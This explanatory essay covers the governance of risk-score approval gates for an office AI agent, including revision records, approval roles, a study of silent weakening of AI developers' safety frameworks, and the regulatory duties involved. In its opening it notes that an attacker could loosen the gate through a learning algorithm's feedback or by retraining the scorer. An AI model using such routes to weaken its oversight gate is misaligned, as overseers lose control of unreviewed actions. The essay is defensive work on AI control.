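The rule must also cover every way of loosening the gate. If the company retrains its scoring model and all scores fall by half, more actions will run without approval even though the cut-off is still 0.02. Software therefore shouldn't be able to lower scores by itself either. Marín and Chaudhary's system has a gap of this kind. Besides the controller, it has a learning algorithm that chooses among several drift thresholds, which they describe as a slower way to reduce restrictions. The algorithm's penalty for a needless block is twice its penalty for a missed anomaly, so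 it tends to choose looser settings. An attacker who could influence its feedback might use it to loosen the gate.

Marín and Chaudhary have not tested their system's performance. They support it with two calculated attack scenarios and a comparison with failures that other researchers documented. They also call the one-way rule the weakest part of their theory, because it blocks one kind of attack without limiting how far an attacker could distort the risk estimates in other ways. The rule also cannot prevent drift, because an unchanged cut-off still lets through riskier actions when the odds of harm rise.

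### When to retire the reference

A fixed reference eventually stops being a fair comparison. In medical research, the constancy assumption is that the standard treatment still works as well as it did when first tested. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* gives the example of a vaccine that is 95% effective over two months but 88% effective over six. If a six-month trial assumed the 95% figure, a new vaccine that matched the old one would look more effective than it was.

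For the office agent, the company should retire the reference if the work has changed so much that the old tasks no longer represent it, or if people have redefined harm and nobody can relabel the old actions. It may also have to retire the reference if a supplier withdraws the old model and the two versions can no longer run on the same tasks. If the agent has become much safer, a new reference can protect that improvement. But the company should not retire a reference because new versions keep failing the comparison, since the comparison is meant to detect those failures.

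The replacement needs a solid record of its own. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025) points out that doctors learn little about two poorly tested treatments by showing that they are similar. A version released last week is therefore a poor reference, even if it has had no incidents.

Lonkar requires a bridge test before each replacement. The company compares the new reference with the old one on fresh data, using a tolerance chosen in advance, and counts the test against the same error budget. Unless one of the tests was wrong, the total decline from the first reference is at most the current margin plus the tolerances of all the bridge tests. If the office company replaces its reference three times with a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points each, and allows new versions a margin of 0.1 points, the harm rate can rise by at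 most 0.25 points, from 0.5% to 0.75%. With a tolerance of zero, replacements add nothing to the total, but each new reference has to be measurably safer than the old one to have a good chance of passing.

This sum works only if harm has the same definition throughout and the bridge tests use the same mix of tasks. If the agent has moved from handling meeting invitations to payroll, bridge tests on the old tasks can't show how much risk the company has added. The people who set the tolerated risk then have to check the new reference's harm rates against it and decide afresh whether to approve that reference.

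## Recording and approving revisions so that loosening is visible

The company can compare a proposed revision with the original reference, or count it against a revision budget, only if it knows about every earlier revision. The gate's configuration file contains only the current cut-off, so the company needs to record each revision, just as it needs to log each action.

### What the record should hold

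This invented entry is for the office company's third attempt to raise its cut-off:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old and new value | Cut-off raised from 0.025 to 0.030 |
| Direction | Looser: about 25 more actions a day run without review |
| Tolerated risk | 2%, unchanged |
| Reason | Scores in this range overstate the risk |
| Evidence | 1,000 sandbox runs of held actions scored 0.025 to 0.030, of which reviewers judged 8 harmful |
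| Share of the error budget | 0.34% |
| Proposed by | Head of client services |
| Approved by | Chief risk officer |
| Change since the original | Cut-off up 50% from 0.020; about 60 more unreviewed actions a day |
| Expires | After 90 days or at the next release, whichever is sooner; the cut-off then returns to 0.020 |

Each entry should state on its own line whether the revision loosens or tightens the gate, because the threshold values alone may not show this. In Chen and colleagues' gate, a higher threshold is stricter because a high score means safe. Retraining a scoring model can also loosen a gate without changing its threshold. The company should record any change that lets more actions run unreviewed or makes harm harder to notice, including a narrower definition of harm or a lower audit rate.

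The line on total change shows how far small steps have gone, which an approver can't tell from the latest proposal alone.

A looser setting should expire unless someone renews it based on current evidence. If everyone forgets to renew it, the gate becomes stricter, which is the safer mistake. A tighter setting should have a review date instead, because automatic expiry would loosen the gate without anyone deciding to.

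The company should also keep rejected proposals, so that nobody can take one to a new approver as if it were the first attempt.

### Who may approve a looser limit

The people who run the agent pay for alarms and approvals every day, while much of the harm falls on clients, often later. Suppose the gate holds an action that has a 4% chance of doing harm. With the costs used earlier, running it without review saves $8 and adds $16 in expected harm, assuming that a reviewer would have caught the mistake. The company as a whole therefore loses $8, even though a department that pays for reviews but not for harm saves $8. The department's managers can sincerely believe that the alarms are a nuisance, because their budget includes the reviews but not the harm.

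These managers and reviewers should still be able to propose a looser limit and supply evidence for it, because they know best which alarms are pointless. Someone else should decide whether to approve it. That person shouldn't be held accountable only for harm, or they would have little reason to approve anything.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division for developers of the most advanced models in the EU. The executives who run research or products also manage the risks of that work. An executive who does not run research or product development monitors how they do it. A board committee oversees both, and an internal auditor or similar person reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate. Smaller companies can use a simpler version in which one member of senior management does the monitoring.

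Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and interprets the policy when it is unclear, so the board is the main check if the officer proposes to change a rule that has become inconvenient.

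### A study of published safety frameworks

Little public evidence shows how companies revise cut-offs for deployed agents. Outsiders can more easily follow revisions to safety frameworks, in which AI developers describe which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change these commitments without telling readers. Most of these changes were not based on logged outcomes, so the study shows how institutions revise limits but doesn't test the statistical methods for doing so.

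Zhu collected every public version still retrievable from twelve developers, 43 documents in all, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether worded with "must" or only "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result.

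In eight of the pairs, the developer published its own account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| What the developer's account tells the reader | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that this commitment, or its general class, changed | 134 | 34% |
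| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The silent revision rate is 30% if only the last row counts as silent, and 64% if the vague announcements count too. The other four pairs have no rate because they were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

The middle row includes some important changes. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In the next version, it referred only to "historical rates", and it described the definitions as sharpened when it announced the update. Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its change log, but not that it would now discuss improvements every twelve months instead of every six. Meta stated plainly that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

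Across all twelve pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases (75%) they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases the share is 70%. Both figures leave out 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, the 230 cases would make up about 48% of all changes.

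Under the strict reading, which counts vague announcements as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If vague announcements aren't counted, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. So developers left out the two kinds of change about equally often, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more likely to be vague about it. The test behind the 70% and 52% treats changes in the same document as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The gap between those two figures was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, though in one by only two percentage points.

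### How far to trust the coding

AI models did much of the coding. A Claude model went through all 710 rows first, and Zhu then checked 244 of them individually against the texts. Zhu also checked a sample of 45 from the other 466 and changed one.

Zhu had the model repeat the whole pass three times and re-examined the 249 rows on which any run disagreed with the existing codes. New instances of the model then coded those rows again without seeing the earlier answers. The strict rate hardly changed, going from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate fell mainly because many changes first coded as silent were mentioned vaguely somewhere. The 30% figure therefore depends heavily on what counts as a mention.

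Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and their direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced them. Agreement on announcement was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so a different coder would probably change the results by a few percentage points without reversing them.

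Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the rules and knew the hypothesis. All the model coders came from Anthropic, whose policy supplies two of the twelve pairs. It is unclear whether 64% is unusually high, because nobody has measured the rate for other kinds of safety document. The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting, and fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections and treated a section as announced if the account identified any change in it.

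### Why a list of changes works better than an explanation

Longer accounts of a revision were not much more informative. The share of silent changes fell more clearly as the number of separate items in the account rose, although eight pairs are too few for a firm estimate. Microsoft published six items for 21 material changes, and 86% of the changes were silent under the strict reading. OpenAI published twelve items for 42 changes, and 57% were silent.

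Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most of its policy revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of them. But the redline did not make clear whether those two changes made the policy stricter or looser. Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, in February 2026.

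Old versions have to stay available too. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a change log covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the log against them. Meta once replaced a framework file without changing its version number, and the new text no longer covered models that matched the most advanced ones without surpassing them. The office company should therefore store every old setting and scoring model with the revision record.

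### Reasons for weakening a limit

Developers sometimes weaken a limit because they think they now understand the risk better. In May 2025 Anthropic added to the kinds of company insider that one of its security standards didn't have to protect against. It argued in its change log that the few employees who might be able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk.

Other limits prove impractical. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of past versions that one round finished three days late. The next policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. This explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed both the delay and the extension. Still, the company doubled a limit just after exceeding it, and its explanation gave no reason to stop at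 six months rather than nine.

Competition is the most contested reason, and Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-documented case. In 2023 the company committed to pausing training of larger models, or delaying their release, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety procedures in time. In the 2024 version, Anthropic said that if the safeguards for a dangerous model weren't ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and it allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. In the change log, the company described this version as keeping the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but Zhu classifies the change as a silent weakening.

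In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that test results were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

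*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise and that some concluded voluntary safety commitments are worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic in the post's LessWrong discussion replies that the old policy read as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

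The argument from competition could be correct, but following it means tolerating more risk from the company's own models because of what others do. Logged outcomes can't show whether that is right. If the office company's rivals drop their approval steps, it may have to choose between losing clients and accepting a 3% risk. If it accepts the risk, the record should show that people raised the tolerated risk from 2% to 3%.

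A revision is also harder to judge when a system has just reached the limit. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework because the old one no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had just found that an upcoming model might meet the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability. But it also paused work on that model and introduced costly new monitoring, so the timing alone doesn't show that it wanted a weaker rule.

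### How deviations become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch.

Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with damaged rings, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to support the earlier judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people followed the official procedures for accepting risk and gradually accepted a wider range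 of damage, without knowingly breaking the rules.

The shuttle's 24 safe returns before Challenger's last flight were weak evidence, because they are consistent with a chance of loss as high as 12% per flight. The office company could make the same mistake if the gate let through a few actions above the cut-off, nothing went wrong, and managers then treated the higher level as normal. The record's line on total change would show such a shift.

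Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which each group in an organisation of specialists knows about its own deviations but nobody sees them all together. Zhu thinks this could explain why developers' accounts of their revisions are so incomplete. The people who write a change log would describe the changes they intended and overlook the individual commitments that changed as a result. Structural secrecy would not explain why weakenings go unannounced more often than strengthenings. For this, Zhu draws on research on organisations that present themselves to outsiders as better than their conduct justifies, but does not claim that developers hide changes on purpose.

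The office company could have the same problem without any bad intent. One team might retrain the scoring model, another narrow the definition of harm, and a third reduce the audits, each for a good reason. Only a single record of all three would show that the gate had become looser.

### What the rules require

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers of the most advanced models to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to state in them what would trigger an update. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute doesn't define "material modification".

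The EU code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each update to a framework needs a version number, a date and a change log that describes how and why the text changed. The developer must give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days. It must also reassess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. The code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents, near misses and safeguards that have become less effective, so logged outcomes can trigger a review. The reassessment must cover every case in which the developer failed to follow its own framework.

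Neither set of rules requires developers to list every changed commitment and say whether it was loosened or tightened. Zhu argues that both should, because a developer can meet the present duties with a general explanation that leaves readers to find the changes. Under the strict reading, 60% of changes were silent in the three revisions before the Californian law took effect, and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no improvement.

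Medical regulators have taken a different approach, which suits an office gate better because it covers frequent technical changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers of AI-based medical software ask for approval of future changes along with the product. According to the FDA, a plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their impact. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The plans are optional, and some modifications outside the plan still need a new application.

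The office company could write a plan of this kind for its gate:

- **Modifications:** engineers may recalibrate the score and move the cut-off anywhere between 0.010 and 0.020.
- **Protocol:** they use fresh random audits, a test and sample size fixed in advance, and the original reference. If the test fails, they restore the last approved setting.
- **Impact:** the plan estimates how many more harmful actions or needless approvals would result if the test gave a wrong answer.

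A cut-off above 0.020 or any change to the 2% limit would fall outside the plan and need separate approval. The approvers would have judged the method before anyone knew its result.

A plan with wide limits could approve a long series of loosenings in advance, so it should cap both the size of each step and the total change from the original setting. A recalibration that lowers the scores should count towards both caps. The company still has to record every change it makes under the plan, because the approvers agreed to a method before seeing how often engineers would use it or how close the gate would come to the cap on total change.
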